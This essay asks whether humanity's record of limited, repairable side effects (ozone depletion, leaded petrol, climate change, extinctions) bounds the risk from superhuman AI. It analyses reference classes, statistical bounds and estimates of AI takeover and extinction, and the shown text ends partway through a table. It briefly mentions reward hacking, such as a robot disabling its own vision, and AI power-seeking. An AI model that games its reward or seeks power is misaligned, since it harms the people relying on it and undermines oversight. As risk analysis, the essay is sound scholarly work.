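# Does the Human Record of Limited Side Effects Bound the Risk from Superhuman AI?

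## The argument from the human record

Individuals, companies and states have always done damage while pursuing their goals, but most of that damage stayed limited, and people often repaired it. According to the track-record argument, the damage done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than people will therefore also be limited and repairable. The argument is a response to a common worry in AI safety research that a very capable system could do great harm without any hostility, simply because its objective leaves out things that people care about.

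In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a power company wins a contract to deliver a certain number of megawatts by a certain date at a certain price. It builds the dam at the cheapest site, where the reservoir covers the shallows that three villages fish. Nobody at the company wants to destroy the fishery, but the contract doesn't require protecting it, and another site would cost more. When the catch collapses, the villages sue, and the company pays compensation and restocks the water.

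*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer gives the robot reward (the score that training pushes up) only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage. In general, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, and a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

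The lost fishery and the broken vase are both side effects. A **side effect** is a change that an actor causes while pursuing a goal, and that the goal neither included nor ruled out. Later work adopted this usage from Amodei and colleagues, with some variation. The textbook chapter *Social Impact* defines a side effect as something unintended, and gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. "Unintended" is ambiguous in the case of the dam, since the company's surveyors may have known about the fish from the start. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) counts only undesired effects as negative side effects, and cites a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

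Amodei and colleagues point out that some side effects are welcome and need not be avoided, but they expect side effects to be bad on average. The world already reflects human preferences to some degree, so a disruption unrelated to those preferences is more likely to make things worse than better.

The megawatts in the contract and the reward for the box are **proxy objectives**, which are stated or learned goals that stand in for what people want but omit part of it. The robot's designer wanted something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense about everything else in the room". A proxy objective can also fail because a system games it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the same cleaning robot might disable its own vision if it is rewarded for finding no messes. With side effects, the system does complete the task, such as moving the box or supplying the power,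 but causes damage elsewhere.

A **superhuman optimiser** is a system that finds ways to achieve an objective far better than any person or human organisation can. This definition leaves open how single-mindedly the system pursues its objective, and AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why that matters. A strict utility maximiser evaluates everything by one consistent standard and takes any effective opportunity to do better by it. A less coherent system can tend to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances and still pass up many chances to promote it. Both could be superhuman, but only the strict maximiser will reliably break a vase in its path to save half a second.

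### The premises and the disputes over them

Set out in steps, the track-record argument runs as follows.

1. Human actors pursue goals that omit much of what other people value.
2. The side effects of human actors have been limited and correctable.
3. Superhuman optimisers are relevantly similar to human actors.
4. So the side effects of superhuman optimisers will probably be limited and correctable.

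A harm is "correctable" here if the people who suffer it can notice it, stop it and largely repair it, as the villages did with their lawsuit.

Premise 1 gives the argument its force. The worry about AI rests on incomplete objectives, and the reply is that the world has always had actors with incomplete objectives and has coped. Few would deny that human goals leave things out, but how much they leave out is open to question. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, observes that people who ask for a goal usually want it subject to implicit safety constraints. A human engineer already follows most of those constraints. For example, a contract to build a dam does not need a clause forbidding the engineer to drown nearby villagers. The written goal may therefore omit far more than the goal the engineer actually pursues, and if the comparison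 is with a robot that has only the written goal, premise 1 is weaker than it looks.

Premise 2 is a historical claim that historians, ecologists and economists can check. People dispute which harms to count, over what period to count them, and whether a harm counts as corrected if someone other than the victims was compensated.

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about premise 3, the claim of relevant similarity. Differences in capability, goal structure, speed or dependence on other people could each undermine the comparison, and even a small difference in goals could matter a great deal. A comment under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to leave almost no chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it. Most human societies would pay far more than a trillionth (about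 $100 a year for all of humanity) to preserve the environment or to avoid killing strangers. On this reasoning, very little benevolence is enough to explain the good human record, because an actor with vast resources can act on even slight concern using a tiny share of them. The comment treats whether an AI would have that slight concern as an open question, and calls it the crux. Premise 3 is plausible in the respect that matters most if the AI would have it, but if the AI's concern for people is exactly zero, it lacks what explains the human record.

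Another dispute over premise 3 concerns correction. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report a claim from a 2019 interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the small failures. Correction has usually worked this way with human actors too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI capabilities will grow or how a future system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. This is a good reason to prepare, but it does little to show that the small failures won't come first or that people won't learn from them.

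Someone could accept all three premises and still wonder how strong a "probably" they support in the conclusion.

### Reference classes and the outside view

The track-record argument is a statistical syllogism: most members of a class have some feature, this case belongs to the class, so this case probably has the feature. The class is the **reference class**, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case from how often it occurred before. Here the reference class is human actors pursuing goals, and the outcome is limited, correctable damage.

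Any case belongs to many classes at once, and each class can give a different estimate of its risk. Suppose we want to know the chance that a particular aircraft will crash on its next flight. In this invented example, the crash rate is one in five million flights for all airliners, one in two million for this maker's aircraft, one in ten million for this airline, and one in a million for aircraft of this age. All four rates are correct, yet the highest is ten times the lowest. Combining the descriptions does not help much. There may be only eleven aircraft of this age from this maker in this airline's fleet, and if none of them has crashed, the crash rate for that class is zero, which is not a credible estimate of the risk.

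This is the reference class problem, in which different classes give different frequencies and the data alone do not determine which class to use. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1876), with the example of John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of fifty who may or may not live to sixty-one. Hans Reichenbach named the problem in 1949. Both men were frequentists, who held that probabilities are frequencies in long series of events. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, notes that they raised the problem as an objection to assigning a probability to a single case. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that almost every interpretation of probability faces some version of it, and that the theories that escape do so by leaving too much unexplained about what probabilities are or how they should guide belief.

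Outside knowledge sometimes determines the relevant reference class. For example, mechanics explains why a die's symmetry affects how it lands and the croupier's name does not. Hubert bases a general answer on this idea, using physical theory to fix the relevant class. No comparable theory yet identifies which features of an actor keep its side effects small.

A recent reply is more relaxed. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, contends that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem", because probabilities are outputs of prediction methods and people can choose a method to suit their purpose. The test is calibration. A set of predictions is calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen:

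$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An insurer that covers ten thousand aircraft needs the right total number of crashes and can use whichever table delivers it, without caring which aircraft go down.

With AI, however, nobody has ten thousand superhuman optimisers to spread the risk across. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to assume over only a few high-stakes decisions, and suggests that more risk aversion may then be sensible. A method's good past calibration still gives some reason to trust its next prediction, but that reason is modest, and the track-record argument relies heavily on it.

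Forecasters have nonetheless had success with reference classes in practice. The **outside view** is the practice of forecasting a case from the statistics of similar past cases, without predicting in detail how the case itself will unfold. The inside view is the practice of forecasting by reasoning forward from the particulars of the case.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view for projects such as railways and tunnels, where planners who focus on the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. In 2004, the promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh estimated its base cost at £255 million and added about 25% to allow for contingencies and optimism. Reviewers used a reference class of 46 comparable rail projects to estimate that the line would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and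 £400 million to cut the risk of one to 20%.

In that example, the outside view made the forecast more pessimistic. The track-record argument uses the same technique to make a forecast more optimistic, which isn't wrong in itself. The more serious problem is that the method relies on precedent, so, as *Delusion and Deception* acknowledges, it may fail to predict extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent. This hardly matters for a tram, but it matters for superhuman optimisers because people who worry about them are worried about that kind of outcome.

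### A different argument from past fears

People often confuse the track-record argument with the **fear-record argument** that past fears of new technology were excessive, so the fear of AI is too. Both appeal to history for reassurance, but their reference classes differ. The track-record argument is based on how much damage past actors did, and the fear-record argument on how many past warnings came true.

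Either argument can fail while the other holds. If nearly every past alarm about a new machine was baseless, that would support the fear-record argument, but the track-record argument could still fail because a superhuman optimiser might lack everything that kept dam companies in check. The fear-record argument would fail if the alarms were mostly sound, though the damage people warned of might well have been limited and repaired, as the track-record argument claims.

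The two records can depend on each other. If engineers warn that a dam will burst, the builder thickens the wall, and the dam holds, this is a success in the record of actors but looks like a false alarm in the record of warnings, even though the dam held because of the warning. Anyone who cites both records as independent support for calm about AI counts that dam twice.

### Impossible, improbable or repairable

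People draw at least three conclusions from the human record, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that AI harm is impossible, that it is improbable, and that it will be survivable and repairable.

No track record could show that harm is impossible, because an event that has never happened may still happen. The Florida vacuum cleaner is already a counterexample to that claim. A more careful version, that catastrophic harm is impossible, needs a mechanism that rules catastrophe out. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report one candidate, the claim that people can always turn off a computer network, even if doing so is painful. They doubt that switching off would be possible. Whoever is right, this is the appropriate kind of claim, because it concerns what a system can do rather than what dam builders did. The survey also separates denial that the danger exists from scepticism about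 its extent, and the track-record argument belongs with the scepticism.

Showing that harm is improbable requires a frequency from a defensible reference class, a reason to think that the frequency carries over to AI, and some statement of how improbable the harm is. Hard statistics may be too much to ask for. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings, and remarks that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. A sceptic may also call catastrophe improbable on the basis of judgement, but then cannot dismiss a high estimate merely for resting on judgement too.

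How likely a catastrophe is matters more than whether we call it improbable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in a note dated May 2022, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. That estimate already includes an attempt, made "hazily", to allow for doubts from the outside view. A risk of 11% would count as improbable in ordinary speech, but people would not board an aircraft with an 11% chance of crashing.

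The conclusion that harm will be survivable and repairable is compatible with a great deal of harm, so an average over past cases is little evidence for or against it. It depends on how bad the worst cases are and on whether the people who would repair the damage still have the means. The villages in the dam case recovered their losses because courts existed, the company obeyed them, and villagers survived to bring the suit. Amodei and colleagues warn that systems with direct control over the world, such as machines that run industrial processes, can cause harms that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

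Human extinction is the extreme case. It would leave nobody to repair the damage, and the human record could not include it, however high the risk had been. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, argues that people should not expect to avoid extinction by default, given the known failings of human reasoning and coordination. It adds that AI systems might become able to cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If so, even a sound argument from the human record about superhuman optimisers would not cover all of the danger.

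## How limited and how correctable human side effects have been

Five large cases can test the second premise of the track-record argument, that human side effects have been limited and correctable. Three come from industry: the thinning of the ozone layer, lead from petrol, and carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. The other two are the much older extinctions of large mammals on most continents and of birds on islands after people arrived.

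These are among the worst cases on record, and the worst cases matter most for judging the risk from AI. They are not representative, since the typical side effect is more like the loss of a local fishery to a dam.

| Case | Goal | First use or arrival | Harm noticed | Action | Measured damage | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Safe refrigerants, spray propellants | 1930s | 1974 (theory), 1985 (ozone hole) | 1987, Montreal Protocol | Up to 60% of overhead ozone gone in the Antarctic spring | Harm to health from past ultraviolet exposure |
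| Leaded petrol | Smoother-running engines | 1923 | 1924 (factory deaths), 1965 (general contamination) | 1970s (United States) to 2021 (Algeria) | About 824 million IQ points lost in the United States | Mental ability lost in childhood |
| Carbon dioxide | Heat and power | 18th century, at industrial scale | 1896 (prediction), 1938 (first claim of measured warming) | 1992, UN climate convention | About 1.36°C of human-caused warming by 2024 | Centuries of sea-level rise |
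| Large mammals | Meat and hides | About 50,000 years ago or earlier (Australia), 15,000 or earlier (Americas) | 1796, as extinction | None in time | At least 161 species, cause partly disputed | Every lost species |
| Island birds | Food and farmland | About 3,000 years ago in the remote Pacific | 17th century | 1616 (Bermuda), mostly 20th century | About 1,300 to 1,500 species | Every lost species |

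### CFCs and the ozone layer

In the 1920s, the American chemist Thomas Midgley was looking for a safer refrigerant than the gases then in use, which could catch fire or poison people. He developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. The PBS documentary *Ozone Hole* says he "was just trying to make things better", and CFCs did make things better for people with refrigerators.

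CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that they drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* recounts that in 1971 James Lovelock and colleagues measured the two most common CFCs in the air and could account for almost all of the amount ever produced. The gas eventually reaches the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction cycle intact, so it can destroy more.

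Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974. Early forecasts were mild. According to Physics Today, a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences evaluation suggested that global ozone might fall by 5–9% over a century.

Then in 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that the ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and before 1979 nobody had observed a value below 220. NASA's lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. In some places up to 60% of the ozone overhead disappeared each spring, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Ozone* by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

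No model had predicted the hole, as the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen recalled in *Paul J. Crutzen* (2000), an interview with Astrid Gräslund. Researchers had thought of the Antarctic stratosphere as a "dead part of the world" where ozone was especially stable. Most of the chlorine up there sits in fairly harmless molecules that chemists call reservoirs. But in the polar winter, at around −80°C, tiny frozen particles form, and reactions on their surfaces turn the reservoir molecules into aggressive forms of chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, the following cycle begins:

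$$
\begin{aligned}
2\,(\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_3} &\rightarrow \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O_2})\\
\mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{ClO} &\rightarrow \mathrm{Cl_2O_2}\\
\mathrm{Cl_2O_2} + \text{sunlight} &\rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_2}\\[4pt]
\text{Net:}\quad 2\,\mathrm{O_3} &\rightarrow 3\,\mathrm{O_2}
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle step needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) to meet, so the rate of ozone loss rises with the square of the ClO concentration:

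$$\text{rate of loss} \propto [\mathrm{ClO}]^2$$

Crutzen estimated that chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about six times its natural level. Ozone destruction of this kind increases with the square of the chlorine level, so it became about $6^2 = 36$ times faster. This relationship makes the harm hard to foresee, because the first few decades of emissions did little visible damage, and anyone projecting from them would have expected little more.

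Governments responded quickly once they knew about the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which controls the production and use of CFCs and similar chemicals, and every country has since ratified it. Over 99% of the controlled substances have been phased out, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures reported by TerraDaily.

Repair takes much longer. Crutzen told Gräslund that CFCs are too dilute in the air to remove, and that every proposal for mending the ozone layer was impractical. People could only stop adding more and wait. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by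 about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, more than 130 years after the first CFC refrigerators.

Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the Antarctic air cold. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

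### Leaded petrol and carbon dioxide

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, in which fuel explodes unevenly in the cylinder. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, so its manufacturers knew by then that it was dangerous in large doses.

The harm to everyone else was harder to see. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans' bodies contained about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

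*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates from blood surveys and records of petrol use that lead lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 2.6 points on average, or about 824 million points in total. For people born in the late 1960s, the average loss was about six points. These figures depend on an assumed relation between blood lead and IQ, so they could be much too high or much too low. A very large harm of this kind can escape notice because no parent can tell that a child would have scored three points higher without the lead.

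Lead levels in American children's blood have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s. The correction worked extremely well for later children, but the people who had already lost IQ points to lead didn't get them back.

Carbon dioxide is the least corrected of the industrial cases. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more of it would warm the planet, and Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that the warming had begun. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Annual fossil fuel emissions have since grown by more than half, to a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific tally. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) puts human-caused warming at 1.36°C in 2024.

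Gräslund suggested to Crutzen that it was probably easier to persuade people to give up spray cans than cars. CFCs had a limited number of uses, and industry found substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and Crutzen expected poorer countries to want as much energy per person as rich ones.

*Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon et al., 2009) found that global temperatures would stay close to their peak for at least a thousand years after carbon dioxide emissions ended, and that the sea would keep rising for centuries. A defender of the track-record argument can fairly say that the correction is still under way and that clean energy has become far cheaper. But the harm is still growing, so climate change can't yet count as an example of successful correction.

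### Large mammals and island birds

A hunter who kills a mammoth intends its death, but the extinction of the species is a side effect the hunter can't foresee. Very large animals breed slowly, so killing even a few more each year can push deaths above births and wipe out a population over many centuries, without any generation noticing much change. Europeans did not establish that species could go extinct until 1796, when Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths were unlike any living elephant.

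Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count at least 161 large mammal species lost in the past 50,000 years. Plant-eaters over a tonne fared worst, with only 11 of 57 species surviving.

Researchers disagree about how many of these losses people caused. Many of the animals vanished near the end of the last ice age, when the climate was changing quickly and people were spreading, so the two causes are hard to separate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) compared dated remains of North American megafauna with dated traces of people and found that the animals' decline followed falling temperatures and showed no clear link to human population size. Lorenzen and colleagues (2011) found that the causes varied by species. Climate alone could explain the disappearance of the woolly rhinoceros, for example, but not that of the wild horse in Eurasia.

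Other evidence suggests that people caused the extinctions. Sandom and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, mapped 177 lost species of mammal, using a lower size limit and a longer period. They found that losses were heaviest where modern humans met animals with no earlier experience of any human species, and that climate had at most a weak effect, confined to Eurasia. Most of these animals had also survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. The climate changed for ground sloths on Cuba and Hispaniola too, but they outlived their mainland relatives by about 5,000 years and died out after people reached the islands.

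The case against hunting as the cause also has a weakness. Counts of dated remains measure population only roughly, because they depend on which remains survived and where people dug, and a few hunters could have been enough to wipe out slow-breeding animals. People were probably the main cause worldwide, though climate contributed more in some regions than in others. The exact split makes little difference to the verdict on premise 2, because even if climate alone eliminated half of the 161 species, people would still have helped to eliminate about eighty.

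The evidence from islands is much clearer, because people reached different islands thousands of years apart and bird species disappeared after each arrival. Settlers hunted birds and cleared forests, and the rats that travelled with them ate eggs and chicks. In New Zealand, all nine species of moa, which were large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of human settlement.

Many species died out without leaving any known trace. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke et al., 2023) estimates that around 1,300 to 1,500 bird species have gone extinct, or roughly one in nine. The estimate starts from about 640 known extinctions and uses New Zealand, which has an unusually complete fossil record, to infer how many researchers have missed elsewhere. The number of undiscovered extinctions comes from a model and could change,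 but the known losses alone show that the harm was neither small nor reversible.

### What people have put right

None of these side effects has so far come close to ending civilisation. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and in that time people released nearly all the lead, all the CFCs and most of the carbon dioxide.

People also deserve credit for protecting the ozone layer. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Governments prevented this with a treaty agreed only two years after the ozone hole was discovered, before scientists had fully explained it. Crutzen said that the full explanation took three or four years, and that political decisions became easier once it was available.

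Conservation has had some success even against extinction. Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated that it had saved 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species since 1993. As early as 1616, the governor of Bermuda issued a proclamation against the slaughter of the cahow, a seabird that settlers were eating in huge numbers. The proclamation came too late to do much good, and for three centuries people believed the bird was extinct. In 1951 naturalists found 18 nesting pairs on rocky islets, and conservationists have been rebuilding the population ever since.

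### How much of the record was luck

Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), that ozone depletion could easily have been much worse. Crutzen and Brauch (2016) give two reasons in *Paul J. Crutzen*.

The first concerns who was measuring ozone. Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had done so in harsh conditions since the late 1950s, with no particular reason to expect a hole. Crutzen argued that if they had given up, the discovery might have come much later, governments would have felt less urgency, and another hole might have opened over the high northern latitudes. Chance also played some part. In Harrison and Shallcross's *A hole in the sky*, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, recalls that his job was to digitise a backlog of handwritten readings,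 which happened to cover the decade in which ozone began to fall.

Finding the ozone hole depended less on luck than it might seem. NASA's satellites had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1979, so someone would probably have found the hole before long without Farman's team. The team was also there more because of good practice than chance, since a public body had paid for decades of routine measurements.

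Crutzen's second reason is harder to answer. Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine, but he estimated that it was almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone, atom for atom. Later ozone assessments use a factor nearer sixty, which makes little difference to his argument. Chlorine destroys the most ozone only after reactions on cold particles have activated it, and this largely confines the ozone hole to the polar spring. Most bromine is kept active by ordinary reactions in the gas, without cold particles. Crutzen concluded that if industry had developed bromine compounds in place of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole "everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s".

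Crutzen concluded that "we have been extremely lucky," because nobody had worried about the effects of either element on the atmosphere before 1974. The damage would therefore probably have come before chemists had the knowledge to identify it or the instruments to make the critical measurements.

Chlorine was the more practical choice because bromine is scarcer and more expensive, although manufacturers did use some bromine compounds, called halons, in fire extinguishers. But bromine's price is unrelated to its effect on ozone. Midgley had no more reason to think about the stratosphere than the hunters had to think about the birth rate of mammoths, and he would have had no warning if the cheaper element had been the more destructive one.

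Other corrections also depended on accidents. Patterson came to study lead pollution because contamination kept spoiling the lead measurements he was using to work out the age of the Earth. American petrol companies began to sell unleaded fuel widely in the 1970s partly because new cars had catalytic converters to meet smog rules, and lead ruins the converters. Crutzen also described plans for hundreds or even thousands of supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust he and the chemist Harold Johnston expected to break down ozone. Cost and noise, which had nothing to do with ozone, did much to keep those fleets from being built.

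The luck matters because the track-record argument uses past cases to judge how well people would handle new kinds of side effects from AI. The ozone case is some evidence about that if the damage stayed small because people noticed it and acted, but not if it stayed small because chlorine is milder than bromine. Both played a part, and nobody can say in what proportion, but Crutzen's argument is a reason to think that luck played a large one.

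He recommended continuing to watch the stratosphere for many years. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, September 2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing.

### Whose losses count

For humanity as a whole, the harm in all five cases has been limited so far, but some groups have suffered much more than others. Children in countries that kept leaded petrol until the 2000s breathed its fumes for decades after richer countries had begun to phase it out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2022 that death rates from floods, droughts and storms over the previous decade were 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. Most people in the vulnerable regions had contributed very little to global warming.

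Side effects have nearly wiped out some peoples. Europeans who crossed the Atlantic after 1492 brought smallpox, measles and other diseases with them, mostly without meaning to. Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, estimate that about 60 million people lived in the Americas before contact, and that epidemics, along with war and slavery, killed around 90% of them within roughly a century. Both figures are uncertain, and the conquest itself was not a side effect. World population totals show only a setback followed by growth, even though whole societies in the Americas ceased to exist.

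A defender could reply that the track-record argument is only about humanity's survival, and that humanity did survive all of this. That position is consistent, but it weakens the claim considerably, because "limited" then means only that the harm did not kill everyone, and "correctable" that some people were left to recover. Few of the people the argument is supposed to reassure would accept an AI system with side effects on the scale of those epidemics.

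The people who corrected the damage also had some power over whoever was causing it. The villagers in the dam case could sue, and governments whose citizens faced more ultraviolet light could ban CFCs. The moa could not stop the settlers, and the settlers had little reason to stop before the moa were extinct. Premise 2 is therefore roughly true of harm that people do to humanity as a whole, often false of harm to particular peoples, and plainly false of harm to many other species, which faced a far more capable actor.

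## How a track record becomes a bound, and when the bound carries over

No person, company or state has yet brought down civilisation by accident. The track-record argument infers from this that the risk from AI is low. That inference requires first a **bound**, an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that holds under stated assumptions, and then a **transfer**, using a frequency from one kind of case as evidence about another.

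### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose there have been $n$ past cases in which an actor could have caused a catastrophe, each with the same unknown probability $\theta$ of doing so. If the cases are independent, the probability that none of them ends in catastrophe is $(1-\theta)^n$. A high $\theta$ would make a long clean record very lucky, so statisticians commonly reject any value of $\theta$ that gives the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains solves $(1-\theta)^n = 0.05$:

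$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If a hundred patients take a new drug and none dies of it, the drug could still kill almost 3% of the people who take it.

It is tempting to read this as a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3%. What it means is that if the risk were above 3%, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. To give a probability for the risk itself, we need a prior, a distribution over $\theta$ from before anyone looked at the record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, or Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ and whose mean is 50%. Each clean case multiplies the density by $(1-\theta)$, so $n$ of them turn the prior into Beta(0.5, $n$ + 0.5), with a mean of

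$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Mean risk under the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00005% |

These are risks per case, and there may be many AI systems. If the true risk equals the upper bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next $n$ cases is 95%. If we instead average over the possible risks, starting from a Jeffreys prior, the chance is about 29% for any large $n$. So a thousand clean cases are much weaker evidence that the next thousand will all be clean than that the next one will be.

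The reassuring bound in the last row of the table applies only if the million cases are independent and one unchanging process produced them all. A defender of the track-record argument can claim a very large $n$, because millions of companies have pursued profit without ending civilisation, but can use that row only if those companies meet both conditions.

### Independence and an unchanging process

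Companies are far from independent. Several manufacturers made CFCs, and if the chemistry had been somewhat worse, they would all have contributed to the same catastrophe, so they count as roughly one case as evidence about ozone. If a million firms fall into a hundred groups, and the members of each group cause a catastrophe together or not at all, then $n$ is a hundred, and the upper bound rises from 0.0003% to about 3%.

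It is reasonable to assume an unchanging process for some risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000 a year. Asteroids and volcanoes are about as dangerous now as they were when the record began, so the early years count as much as the late ones. The calculation excludes human-made risks by design.

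Human power has grown enormously over the same period, and for most of it nobody could have ended civilisation, so the relevant $n$ is the number of actors who could have. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, by the usual count, and the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war would be a side effect of fighting it. If each state is one case, the upper bound is 26%. Counting each year or each crisis as a case would lower the bound, though years under the same governments and alert systems are hardly independent either.

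Höltgen proves a result about forecasting methods that depends on a similar condition. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a large population of cases, its average error will be smaller than 0.05 in fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases. A method this biased is therefore unlikely to get a good record over 500 cases by luck. The result lets us expect good predictions only for cases that we can regard as coming from the same population. The dispute is over whether AI systems come from the same population as dam companies, and a larger sample of dam companies can't settle it.

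### Records that only survivors can read

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the worst risks because nobody can look back on their own extinction. To use invented numbers, suppose a type of disaster strikes 100 of every 1,000 inhabited planets and leaves survivors on only ten of them. That leaves 910 planets with anyone to study the past. Historians on only ten of those planets, or 1.1%, will find the disaster in their records, although its true frequency is 10%.

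Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record is not biased in the way a study of only survivors would be. Survival is evidence of safety, because a safer world is more likely to have anyone left in it. In an older example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and finds himself alive after the volley. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think the marksmen meant to miss.

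Thomas's reply seems to answer the claim that survival gives us no evidence. The dispute matters only for disasters that leave few or no observers. If some company had accidentally killed half of humanity, the other half would know about it, so a clean record is ordinary evidence against harm of that size.

### Four reference classes for AI extinction

The most detailed attempt to apply such records to AI is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He estimates the probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, would cause human extinction, based only on how often comparable things have happened. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period. Each weighted mean averages several estimates within a class, with more weight on those he finds more plausible.

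| Reference class | Frequency measured | Range | Weighted mean | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | AI might cause extinction in different ways from hunting or disease |
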